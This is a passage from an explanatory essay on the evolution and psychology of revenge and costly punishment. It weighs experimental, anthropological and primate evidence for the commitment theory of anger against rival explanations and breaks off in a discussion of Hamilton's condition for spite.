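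In all these cases, the target has to guess whether the threat is real. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested threats that were binding. They had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, for 16 rounds with a different partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount. The proposer saw this amount before making an offer, and the responder could not change it.

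A selfish responder facing a selfish proposer should demand 10 euros, because the proposer would then get 2 euros either way and might as well agree. In the experiment, nobody demanded 10. Responders typically committed to about half the money. This raised their earnings to about 5.90 euros by the last round, compared with 3.60 in an ordinary ultimatum game. Agreement was also 21 percentage points more likely. Because fewer deals failed, proposers earned about as much as they did when responders could not commit.

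People therefore give way when a commitment is visible and certain. The weak effects of angry faces probably reflect doubt that the person will punish more than a general refusal to give in to threats.

It is less obvious why responders asked for so little. A dislike of unequal shares cannot fully explain it, because proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game had the same incentive to be greedy and demanded considerably more. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that responders who hold back leave the proposer more room to choose, and that proposers respond by being more generous and less spiteful.

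The payoffs show why a responder might worry about spite. If the responder commits to demanding 9 euros, the proposer can agree and keep 3, or make an offer that is too low and keep 2. By giving up 1 euro, an angry proposer can deprive the responder of 9. A responder who makes a greedy commitment risks the same kind of costly punishment that responders inflict on greedy proposers.

In a third version of the game, both players could commit before either knew what the other had chosen, so they risked making the incompatible demands that Schelling warned about. Some pairs failed to agree in the early rounds, but by the end almost everyone committed to 5 or 6 euros, and nearly all of them reached a deal.

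## Does costly punishment pay the people who inflict it?

The responders in Jena who committed themselves to demanding about half the money kept the gain. The commitment theory can be right about anger only if hot-tempered people similarly do better over a lifetime than calm ones, because otherwise natural selection would not have favoured the temper. But in a group, anyone can benefit when someone else punishes a cheat, including people who would never give up anything to punish anyone.

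### Punishing strangers

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published what is probably the best-known experiment on costly punishment, a public goods game with 240 students in Zurich. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) describes the design. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every unit put in paid 0.4 units to each member of the group. In one part of the experiment, students could then see what the others had given and pay to punish them. Each unit they spent took 3 units from the target. Each part lasted six rounds, and nobody met the same person twice.

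In an experiment described in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (Elster 2005), students' contributions fell over the rounds when they could not punish each other and rose when they could. Students mostly punished people who had given less than the punisher. In this experiment and an earlier one by Fehr and Gächter, punishers spent roughly a fifth of a unit for every unit of difference between the two contributions. At that rate, someone who had given 18 units would spend about 3 to punish a person who had given 3, and that person would lose 9.

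The punisher got none of this money back. Suppose a punished free rider contributes 10 units more in the next round. The three people now grouped with the free rider each earn 4 units more, but the punisher is in a different group. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment. Elster thinks the name fits the consequences, but that the motive is closer to revenge.

Fehr and Gächter also asked students to imagine meeting, by chance, a group member who had given only 2 units when they had given 16 and the other two members had given 14 and 18. On a seven-point scale, 47 percent rated their anger at 6 or 7. When they imagined being the free rider, about 75 percent expected the others to be that angry. If real free riders also overestimate other people's anger, it deters them more than its actual strength warrants, as the threats in the Virginia Tech experiment did.

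However, people are not very good at predicting what they would feel. *Do humans really punish altruistically* suggests that such errors explain some of the earlier evidence for altruistic punishment. In an experiment designed to avoid this and other flaws, victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly envied the unfair person's gains and felt little moral anger. This fits the commitment theory fairly well, because a temper can protect its owner without responding to wrongs against strangers. Philippsen and colleagues also cite several experiments in which making people angry increased punishment, which is better evidence of anger's effect than imagined scenarios are.

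### When the group stays together

A punisher who stays in the same group can earn back money spent on punishment. Suppose someone spends 3 units on punishing a free rider, who then gives 2 units more in every later round. The punisher earns 0.8 units more per round and has recovered the 3 units by the fourth. The two members who spent nothing on punishment also earn 0.8 units more per round. Everyone except the free rider may therefore gain from the punishment, but the punisher gains less than the other two.

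In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested groups that stayed together for 50 rounds. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) explains why they tested longer play. In shorter experiments, groups that could punish often earned less than groups that could not, but their earnings tended to rise as people cooperated more and needed less punishment. Over 50 rounds, the groups that could punish earned more. Gächter's explanation was that free riders now knew there were punishers around: "So punishment just works as a threat" (quoted by Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*).

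National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that good behaviour broke down in the fiftieth and final round, as people tried to get away with behaving badly or punished others with impunity. Punishing in the last round could not improve anyone's later behaviour, so players who had punished only for that purpose would have stopped. Those who still punished apparently wanted to do it for its own sake, which is the kind of motive the commitment theory requires.

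A 2024 experiment, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, found a similar pattern in earnings. Groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but the punishing groups' earnings then rose steadily. Earnings did not rise in groups that expressed disapproval privately, and they fell in groups that did so publicly.

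These results are group averages. A group can do well because it contains punishers even if each punisher does worse than the members who don't punish. Some theories explain punishment as a result of competition between groups, but the commitment theory doesn't, so testing it requires evidence about individuals.

### Do the highest earners punish?

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, and when a game ended, players got new partners who knew nothing about their past. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 in one version and 3 in another. Defecting earned 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. In half of the sessions, players could instead pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

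With this third choice, cooperation rose from 21 to 52 percent of decisions in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly, because punishment used up the gains from cooperation. Players who punished more earned less, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. When a partner defected, the successful players usually defected in return, much as in tit for tat.

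In one of the games, a player cooperated in the first round, met a defector, and then punished in each of the next four rounds while the partner kept defecting. The punisher finished with −10 units and the partner with −9. Defecting in those four rounds instead would have left the punisher with −2 and the partner with 3. Punishing therefore cost the punisher 8 units and the partner 12, without changing what the partner did.

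*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that this result follows from the design. With only two players, someone who stops cooperating hurts only the defector, so no separate punishment is needed. In a larger group, withholding contributions hurts everyone, including those who contributed, so punishment is useful because people can aim it at defectors. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues paired strong players with weak ones and also found that punishment added nothing between two players. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and punishing them sometimes made them defect and retaliate.

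The objection limits what the experiment can show about groups, but many of the wrongs that people avenge involve only two people, as Smith's theft from Jones did. Jones could not have responded by withdrawing his cooperation, though, because he and Smith had never cooperated. The Boston experiment is therefore strong evidence against punishing a partner whom you could simply stop helping, but much weaker evidence against punishing a thief.

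### What anonymous games hide

Another reason punishers did badly in Boston is that new partners could not tell them from players who had never punished. The higher cooperation rates suggest that the possibility of punishment made people more cooperative. If so, they were just as cooperative towards players who would never have punished them, and some of the winners' success may have come from cooperation that the punishers had encouraged.

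The same thing happens in the 4-euro game when proposers cannot tell responders apart and offer everyone 2 euros to be safe. So an experiment that hides who the punishers are measures what they lose by punishing, but not anything they would gain from being feared.

Most of these experiments deliberately prevent players from building a reputation. Fehr and Gächter moved people to new groups, and Gächter, Renner and Sefton changed the players' identification numbers every round. This is a sensible way to test whether people punish without expecting a benefit, but a poor way to test whether punishers do benefit. Elster points out that real life seldom offers such anonymity.

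Miguel dos Santos, Daniel Rankin and Claus Wedekind tested the effect of reputation in 2013. In their game, people decided whether to help each other and could see who had punished others for refusing to help. Known punishers received help more often, which fully made up for the cost of punishing. When the researchers hid the record of punishment, the benefit disappeared. The commitment theory predicts this result, but people who punished calmly in order to be seen would have gained just as much.

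### Revenge against the punisher

A known punisher is also easier to retaliate against. In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to the public goods game in which players could retaliate against those who had punished them. They did so after about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

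Engelmann and Nikiforakis then combined this with longer play. In their experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 groups in each of three versions. One version had no punishment. Another gave players one chance to punish anonymously in each round, as in the 50-round experiment. In the third, players kept the same identification number throughout, saw exactly who had punished whom, and could go on punishing each other within a round until nobody was willing or able to continue. The table gives averages for the second half of the experiment, in which each player started every round with 20 units.

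| Version | Contribution per round | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | 22.67 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 14.76 | 27.69 |
| Open punishment without a fixed limit | 12.53 | 24.34 |

Players contributed nearly as much in the open version, where others could avenge a punishment, as in the anonymous version, where they could not. But some groups in the open version feuded, so spending on punishment did not decline and most of the gain in earnings was lost. Groups in the open version did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment, or significantly less than groups in the anonymous version. With only 10 groups in each version, we can't be sure how much the feuds reduced earnings.

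When people know who a punisher is, they have a reason not to provoke that person, which is the effect central to the commitment theory, but they also know whom to take revenge on. A hot temper therefore benefits the punisher only if the gain from deterrence is larger than the harm from revenge.

The free riders who retaliated were also acting on anger, and their retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish them, so they could keep contributing nothing. A vengeful person can likewise use the threat of retaliation to keep stealing, provided that the victims know what will happen if they object, although commitment theorists usually describe anger as a defence against people who steal or cheat.

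### Punishing the generous

Hetzer and Sornette simulated how a tendency to punish might evolve. It reached the level seen in Fehr and Gächter's experiments if people disliked earning the same as or less than others who had contributed the same or less. But the simulated people could punish only those who had contributed less than they had, whereas real people sometimes punish those who have contributed more, and in some places they often do.

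*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. The rules were close to those in Zurich, except that groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The paper defines punishment as antisocial when the target has contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham did very little of this. It was common in other places, such as Muscat and Athens, and some groups of participants punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The cities differed much less in how they punished free riders.

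Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. Across all 16 cities combined, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the rest. Players never learned who had punished them, so they presumably guessed that it was the high contributors, who had the most reason to. Revenge based on such guesses must often hit people who had punished nobody. Some antisocial punishment may also have been spite, since people can punish a generous player without having been punished themselves.

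People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the available money across cities. In most cities, free riders gave more after being punished, but this response was much weaker where people often punished the generous. Giving more did not protect people from punishment in those cities, just as sharing would not have protected Ann from constant ill will.

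Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. This is some evidence against the idea that a thirst for revenge is most useful where there are no police. People there may well need a fierce reputation, but so do the people they want to deter. Still, Herrmann and colleagues studied university students playing for small sums, and comparing 16 cities can't show which of the many differences between countries matters.

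### Killers and their children

Money in a laboratory is a poor substitute for reproductive success, which is what natural selection acts on. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had better data from the Yanomamö, who live in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil. Many of the villages he studied fought long wars of revenge. In 1988 he reported that about 44 percent of men aged 25 or older had taken part in a killing. Such men, who go through a purification ritual and are called *unokai*, had 4.91 children on average, compared with 1.59 for other men, and more than twice as many wives.

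Much of this difference is due to age, because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. But even among men over 40, killers had an average of 6.99 children and the others 4.19. Critics led by the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that headmen, who usually have several wives, were nearly all *unokai*, so the extra children might come from being headman. Chagnon replied that killers still had more children when he left the headmen out. Later critics calculated that the killers were on average about ten years older than the other men, and argued that Chagnon's age groups were too broad to remove the effect of age.

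The most serious objection is that Chagnon counted only the children of living men. If killing makes a man more likely to die in a revenge raid, the comparison left out the killers who fared worst. Chagnon argued that most of the recent male victims he knew of were too young to have been *unokai*. This weakens the objection somewhat, but he had few such cases.

Even if killers have more children, it may not be because people fear them. Strong, healthy men with many relatives might find it easier both to take revenge and to marry. The commitment theory specifically predicts that other people attack or rob vengeful men and their families less often. Chagnon thought that groups known for swift retaliation suffered fewer attacks, but counting killers' children doesn't test this.

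Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found the opposite in 2009 among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. They interviewed 121 elders about their families and past raids and pieced together the full raiding histories of 95 warriors. The more aggressive men had no more wives or children than the milder ones, and fewer of their children survived.

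Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge explains the difference. The Yanomamö had quieter periods between bouts of raiding, when a successful killer could marry and raise children. The Waorani had little peace between acts of revenge, so a man who had killed many people left his family in constant danger. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact to explain a difference between two peoples. Both studies also compare more violent men with less violent ones in societies where nearly everyone was prepared to take revenge. They don't show how a man with no desire for revenge would have done there, and it's possible that he would have done worst of all.

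### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that laboratory experiments give a misleading picture of how people keep order. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, people mostly deal with free riders by gossip, ridicule and avoidance, and lose little by doing so. The group often decides on serious punishments together, so no individual has to bear the whole burden. Guala found little evidence that people in these societies sustain cooperation by punishing others individually at a loss to themselves, as students do in public goods games.

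Defenders replied, reasonably, that punishment should be rare if the threat of it works, as happened in the 50-round experiment. Guala's supporters objected that the defenders then count both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their view. To answer this objection, researchers need to check whether people behave worse where the threat is missing.

Other replies pointed to cases in the field. Among the Turkana, herders in Kenya with no central authority, men may beat others their age for cowardice in a raid. The cowardice need not have endangered the men giving the beating. But they act after the community has discussed the case, which seems closer to Guala's description than to an angry student spending 3 units alone. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also cite a 2012 field experiment in which fear of retaliation was an important reason people did not punish strangers for breaking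 norms.

Guala's criticism weakens the idea of altruistic punishment more than it weakens the commitment theory. Someone who confronts a free rider for the good of the village gets only a small share of the benefit, so it is unsurprising that people look for less burdensome methods. But the Yanomamö, the Waorani, and the Hatfields and McCoys took enormous risks to avenge personal wrongs such as a theft or a brother's murder. Personal revenge is not rare in the field, though these cases leave it unclear whether it benefited the avengers.

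### When revenge pays and when it becomes a feud

Ben's temper paid if it deterred more than one person in four, assuming that nobody he punished retaliated. If half of the people he punishes are as vengeful as he is and retaliate, each costing him a further 100 euros, a failure costs him 60 euros on average instead of 10. A success still gains him 30, so his temper has to deter two people out of three to break even. If everyone he punishes retaliates, a failure costs him 110 euros and his temper has to deter nearly four people out of five.

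So a vengeful temper helps someone most when the people around them are wary of it but not very vengeful themselves. As vengeful tempers become more common, people may be more careful not to provoke anyone, but each provocation does more harm. The numbers for Ben are invented, but the experiments with counter-punishment suggest that the effect is real and can cancel most of the gains from punishment.

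A feud also requires the two sides to disagree about who started it. If Ann thinks she had a right to grab, she sees Ben's punishment as an unprovoked attack and takes revenge, which Ben sees as a second offence. Each is now angry about something that has already happened, so neither can avoid the next attack by behaving well from now on. Where revenge also falls on relatives, as it did in Appalachia and the Amazon, people can become targets without having done anything.

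Anger therefore benefits the avenger most when both sides recognise the same wrongs and the avenger stops after a punishment that the other side can accept as deserved. It also helps if the wrongdoer can end the matter by apologising or paying compensation. Without such a way out, even people who are tired of a feud may have to continue it. Elster notes that in societies with strong norms of revenge, others may shun people who fail to avenge a wrong.

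Chagnon describes a young Yanomamö man who had lost many close relatives to revenge killings. While training as a nurse in the territorial capital, the man learned that other people had police and laws. He went to the governor and urged him to provide them for the Yanomamö too, so that they would no longer have to fight wars of revenge.

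## Do people punish to deter, and what else could explain revenge?

Many people in societies with police say that the point of punishment is to prevent crime, but they often choose punishments that make little sense for that purpose. This might seem to support the commitment theory, which requires that people punish even when they expect to gain nothing.

Evidence about people's motives for punishing supports the commitment theory only if rival theories predict different motives. An avenger's motive can differ from the reason it evolved. A man who simply wants a thief to suffer would feel the same whether he inherited that desire from ancestors whose tempers frightened thieves off beforehand or from ancestors whose revenge taught thieves not to come back.

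In a reply to McCullough and colleagues, Adams (2013) argues that emotional reactions often influence revenge more than deliberate decisions do. This is probably true of what avengers feel, but revenge could still have evolved to deter.

### Punishing people who will never know

Someone who punishes only to deter has no reason to pay for a punishment that the wrongdoer will never notice. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested whether people would pay for one anyway. They had 111 men in Zurich play 54 games each, always with different people.

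In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money by a number between 2 and 6. In some games, the trustee then chose to return none, a quarter or half of the punisher's share, while a computer decided how much the bystander got back. In others, the trustee decided how much the bystander got back and the computer decided for the punisher. Finally, the punisher received 5 more francs and could spend any of them to take twice as much from the trustee.

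In the "open" games, the trustee learned by letter whether the punisher had punished and by how much. In the "hidden" games, the trustee did not learn this and could not work it out from their earnings, because they did not know how much they had received or how much the computer had returned. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference before they started. In a third set of games, the computer made both decisions for the trustee.

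The table shows whether each motive would lead someone to punish unfair returns more than fair ones.

| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring future unfairness | yes | no | no |
| Making the wrongdoer suffer | yes | yes | no |
| Spite, or dislike of unequal shares | yes | yes | yes |

The men punished unfair returns more than fair ones even when the trustee would never know. In these hidden games, they also punished trustees more harshly for choosing to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice for the trustee. Spite or a dislike of inequality therefore can't fully explain the punishment. The pattern was the same but weaker when the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of them.

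Participants punished most when the trustee would find out. They may have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson, or they may have thought learning of the punishment would itself hurt. Crockett and colleagues cannot separate these two reasons.

Afterwards, the men rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 on a five-point scale and retribution at only 1.75. Men who rated deterrence higher spent more on open punishment relative to hidden punishment, but the retribution ratings did not predict any of their behaviour. People may not recognise in themselves a wish to make others suffer, or may not like to admit it.

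The experimenters paid each man for only one of his 54 games, so each franc he spent on retribution cost him less than 2 centimes on average. The results therefore show that men will pay a little for revenge that cannot deter its target, but not whether they would pay much more.

### Do people choose sentences that deter?

Suppose an embezzler gains $1,000. If the police catch half of all embezzlers, a fine of just over $2,000 is enough to make the crime unprofitable on average. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $10,000. Someone who punishes to deter should therefore want harsher sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. They should also care whether a sentence is publicized, because it can deter only people who hear of it.

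Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, tested whether people follow this reasoning. In their first study, 336 Princeton students each read about a crime and chose a punishment. Some read about an embezzler and others about a man who dumped toxic waste for profit. In another version, the embezzler either sent the money to underpaid factory workers abroad or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. The table gives the average severity chosen, on a scale from 1 to 7.

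| | Less blameworthy crime | More blameworthy crime |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Greater need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The sentences participants gave depended heavily on blame and hardly at all on the need for deterrence. A second study confirmed that its 329 students had noticed the facts about detection and publicity, but these facts still did not affect the sentences they gave.

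The researchers then asked 96 of these students to choose again, once according to what the criminal deserved and once in order to deter. The sentences they thought were deserved averaged 3.7, almost the same as their original choices (3.8). Sentences meant to deter averaged 4.8, but students raised them whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seem to have understood deterrence simply as harsher punishment.

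In a third study, 351 students said how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention, and wanted more of it when the embezzler had a worse motive, but not when the crime was harder to detect.

Other research supports the same conclusion. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier study by the same three researchers, found that people gave longer sentences for more serious crimes but not to criminals more likely to reoffend. *Analysis of personal psychological motivation and social psychological motivation of Retaliatory Justice* reports similar results from university students who judged Chinese cases, except that the students did not respond to the information about detection, apparently because they knew little about company accounts. Carlsmith later studied mock jurors and told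 Jaffe, in *Why people punish*, that "people don't seem to know why they punish".

These participants gave up nothing to punish, and the criminals had not harmed them, so the participants' choices are weak evidence about punishment that requires a sacrifice. The choices do suggest that people's sense of what a wrongdoer deserves is not a hidden calculation about deterrence.

The results also count slightly against any theory that the desire to punish evolved to deter, including the commitment theory, because we might expect such a desire to be stronger against wrongs that usually go undetected. But our ancestors probably had little idea how often thieves escaped detection, so natural selection may have been unable to adjust the desire to those odds.

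### Does revenge without deterrence support the commitment theory?

Some revenge seems even less useful than hidden punishment. In many revenge stories, the hero makes sure the villain knows who is killing him and why, although the villain will be dead a moment later. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, describes "displaced revenge" against people who had nothing to do with the crime. Such revenge gives the criminal no reason to behave better, unless the criminal cares about the person it targets.

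Even revenge on the right person may achieve little. In *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) doubt that it deters people outside the laboratory. Most people do not feel good after taking revenge, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, in which the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer says that revenge generally has little chance of satisfying the avenger. This is compatible with the commitment theory, because a threat is believable if the victim will want revenge once he is wronged, even if he regrets it afterwards.

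In *Revenge*, a review of research across the social sciences, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) argue that revenge has a logic, even though it seems destructive. They suggest studying each act of revenge as part of a wider culture, which the act can also change. An act that brings the avenger nothing might then make sense as part of a custom that protects families, for example. Or the custom might persist only because whoever abandoned it first would be worse off.

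The findings on hidden punishment and sentencing fit the commitment theory, and evidence that people punish only when they expect to prevent something would count against it. But these findings do not support the theory over its rivals. Crockett and colleagues point out that hidden punishment also fits evolutionary models in which punishment works by leaving uncooperative people with fewer descendants, whether or not those people know they have been punished. To favour one explanation, we need findings that the others would not lead us to expect.

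### Revenge as deterrence in repeated dealings

McCullough and colleagues think revenge evolved because it changes how others treat the avenger. A wrongdoer who suffers retaliation learns to expect more of it and leaves the avenger alone, and onlookers learn the same lesson. Revenge can also discourage people from withholding help.

In the commitment theory, the gain comes before any revenge, when someone who foresees it decides not to do wrong. On McCullough's account, revenge can benefit the avenger even if nobody foresaw it. Suppose Ben's revenge costs him 10 euros but teaches Ann to share next time, which would be worth 30 euros to him. Ben then gains on average if the chance that they deal with each other again is more than one in three.

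In five laboratory studies, pairs of people could reward or punish each other 250 times in a row. People who more often punished their partner for harming them got more out of the relationship. Pairs who punished regardless of what their partner had done rewarded each other less. In a 1977 experiment, students gave what they thought were electric shocks to someone who had insulted their essays. They chose weaker shocks if they expected to swap places afterwards. This shows that fear of retaliation restrains people, but the commitment theory predicts that too.

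The theories differ over what should make revenge stronger. If people take revenge to deter future harm, they should take more when they expect to meet the wrongdoer again or when others are watching. McCullough and colleagues cite research that found an argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present. But the third person may also join in, and some experiments found that an audience made no difference.

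McCullough and colleagues also propose that people have a separate system for forgiveness, which holds back revenge when a relationship is valuable and further harm is unlikely. This makes sense if revenge serves to prevent future harm. A temper that evolved as a commitment should make fewer exceptions, because friends who expected forgiveness could take advantage of it.

Revenge in single, anonymous encounters is harder for McCullough's account to explain. McCullough and colleagues reply that people rarely had such encounters in the past, so the desire for revenge misfires today, as when a driver retaliates against a stranger. Their reply is plausible, since missing a chance to deter a neighbour could do more harm than wasting some effort on a stranger.

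The reply that revenge is a misfire when it can't deter has two weaknesses. First, people in experiments adjust how much they cooperate based on the chance of another round, so they can tell lasting relationships from brief ones. Second, the reply is very flexible, because it counts any revenge that deters as the system working and the rest as misfires. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that someone could defend altruistic punishment in the same way.

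### Anger as bargaining

In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) describe another theory, the recalibrational theory, which starts from how much weight people give to each other's welfare. They call this weight a welfare tradeoff ratio. If Ann's ratio towards Ben is 1/2, she will take 1 euro for herself even if it costs him 2, but she won't take 4 euros if it costs him 9. Ben becomes angry when Ann's behaviour shows a lower ratio than he thinks he deserves. His anger leads him to press her to raise it by threatening to harm her or to stop helping her.

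Suppose Ben feels entitled to have Ann value his welfare at least half as much as her own, and she costs him 9 euros. If she gained 4, she gave his welfare too little weight, and he gets angry. If she gained 8, the same loss is acceptable. The theory therefore predicts less anger when the offender gained more, whereas people who were angry because they dislike unequal shares would be angrier.

Sell and colleagues used stories to test this and related predictions in 23 experiments across six cultures, including the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In all six, participants thought the victim would be angrier if the harm was large, if the offender had gained little, or if the offender had known whom they were harming.

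The result about gains is a problem for theories based on deterrence, since deterring someone who stands to gain 8 euros takes a bigger punishment than deterring someone who stands to gain 4. A defender of the commitment theory could reply that revenge is wasted on people whose temptation is too strong to deter. The participants also judged only how angry a character in a story would be, and people may not adjust their revenge in the same way.

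The theories also differ on apologies. An apology usually ends anger, even without compensation, which makes sense if the angry person wants more respect in future. But the commitment theory works only if people are hard to satisfy with words alone. If an apology were always enough, someone could steal, apologise and keep the money, and nobody would fear the victim's temper.

The theories also make different predictions about who should anger easily. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), as summarised by McCullough and colleagues, found that stronger men and more attractive women get angry more easily. The bargaining theory predicts this, because such people can more easily harm others or win allies. The commitment theory might instead predict bad tempers in weak men, who need a commitment more, although they also suffer more if they have to carry out a threat.

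The bargaining theory has the most difficulty explaining hidden punishment. If Ben secretly punishes Ann, she can't learn to value him more, because she never connects the loss with him. Vengeance may therefore be more than anger that has failed to get a better deal.

### Why do onlookers punish?

The theories so far mainly concern victims, but onlookers sometimes punish too. Krasnow et al. (2016) give the example of bystanders in New York who caught a mugger and handed him over to the police. Their explanation, the deterrence hypothesis, is that onlookers may have a personal reason to step in, because someone who mistreats a stranger may well mistreat them later.

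Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that punishing a wrong against someone else shows that the punisher can be trusted. People who benefit from being trustworthy, perhaps because they deal with the same partners for years, often also benefit more from discouraging selfishness. They therefore lose less by punishing than a cheat would, so others can take punishment as a sign of good character. In Jordan's experiments, players entrusted more money to people who had punished a selfish player, and those people did return more.

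The theory also predicts that people will punish less if they have a better way to show their character. When onlookers in Jordan's experiments could help the victim instead, they punished less, and punishing was a weaker sign of whether they could be trusted. In a 2011 experiment by other researchers, about 40 percent of onlookers both punished the offender and compensated the victim, 32 percent only compensated, and 6 percent only punished.

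This may explain why onlookers punish, but not why victims want revenge so much more. In a 2004 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, roughly 60 percent of onlookers punished people who had shared less than half of their money. Their punishments were too mild to make selfishness unprofitable, but the victims' punishments were severe enough. In a public goods experiment that McCullough and colleagues describe, about 90 percent of participants did not punish anyone outside their own group. The commitment theory easily explains the difference between victims and onlookers, as do bargaining and deterrence in repeated dealings, because all three are mainly about wrongs to oneself.

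### Norms and competition between groups

Competition between groups could also explain punishment. If people copy their neighbours, groups can stay different for a long time. A group whose customs include punishing cheats may then grow, conquer its rivals or attract imitators. This process, called cultural group selection, could spread a norm of punishment even if each punisher ends up worse off.

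This explanation fits the public goods experiments in which groups eventually earned more when they could punish. It also helps explain why punishment differs so much between societies. It predicts that people enforce norms that benefit their group, whether or not the punisher gains. The commitment theory predicts that people known to be vengeful benefit, even if everyone else loses. For example, a mafia boss gains from a reputation for burning down the shops of owners who refuse to pay, but the town gets poorer.

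A 1996 ultimatum experiment by John Kagel and colleagues counts against the idea that people follow norms that maximise the group's total money. Players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Proposers gave responders fewer chips when responders were the ones who could get more money for them, whereas a norm that maximised the total would have given them more. Proposers seem to have been aiming for equal amounts of money, or at least using equality as an excuse to keep more chips.

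In an experiment with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, onlookers punished more severely when the victim belonged to their own group, even if the offender was an outsider. If they were punishing to improve behaviour within their group, they should have mainly punished offenders who belonged to it. Their behaviour looks more like a commitment to defend allies than an attempt to reform fellow members. But a group whose members defend each other might also do better against its rivals, so competition between groups may still have played a part.

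Revenge is widespread. McCullough and colleagues cite a survey of 186 societies in which about 90 percent had feuds, personal revenge, or formal procedures that had replaced them. Norms probably influence when people take revenge and on whom, but it is less likely that each society invented the desire for revenge separately.

### What chimpanzees do

Evidence from chimpanzees also suggests that the desire for revenge is older than human norms. In a 2007 experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, chimpanzees retaliated against thieves by pulling a rope that collapsed a table and put the thief's food out of reach.

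Chimpanzees live in lasting groups, so a thief may well return, and the result fits deterrence in repeated dealings at least as well as it fits commitment. It is also weak evidence that chimpanzees will give something up to punish, because the chimpanzee had already lost the food and collapsing the table took only a little effort. In another study from 2007, chimpanzees played a version of the ultimatum game in which rejecting an offer meant losing food. Unlike people, they did not reject unfair offers. Perhaps retaliation evolved first, and the willingness to give something up for it came later, once our ancestors were better at predicting each other's reactions.

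### Which findings favour which explanation?

Several explanations could be true at once, since a person who punishes neighbours in anger can both teach them a lesson and deter strangers who hear about it. The table shows which explanations each finding supports and which are harder to reconcile with it.

| Finding | Favours | Harder to explain for |
|---|---|---|
| People pay to punish someone who will never know | Commitment; group competition | Bargaining; deterrence in repeated dealings, unless revenge misfires |
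| People punish more when the wrongdoer will know | Bargaining; deterrence in repeated dealings | None clearly |
| People expect less anger if the offender gained more | Bargaining | Commitment; deterrence in repeated dealings |
| Apologies end anger without compensation | Bargaining | Commitment |
| Victims punish more than onlookers | Commitment; bargaining; deterrence in repeated dealings | Signalling; group competition |
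| Onlookers punish less when they can help instead | Signalling trustworthiness | Group competition |
| Onlookers mainly protect victims from their own group | Commitment to defend allies | Norms for reforming one's own group |
| Chimpanzees retaliate against thieves | Deterrence in repeated dealings | Human norms as the origin of revenge |

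## Where does spite fit?

A thief can avoid his victim's anger by not stealing, but behaving well doesn't protect people from spite, which also harms those who have done nothing wrong. That is why Ben gained nothing from constant ill will towards Ann. Yet people sometimes harm others who haven't wronged them, such as generous contributors in public goods games, and the commitment theory doesn't obviously explain why.

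### Hamilton's condition for spite

In 1970 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection could favour harming others at a loss to oneself. He had already shown that a gene for helping others can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness here compares the recipient with the population as a whole. It is zero for an average member and negative for someone less related to the helper than average. If the act does harm *h* instead of good, *b* becomes −*h* and the condition becomes

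−*r* × *h* > *c*.

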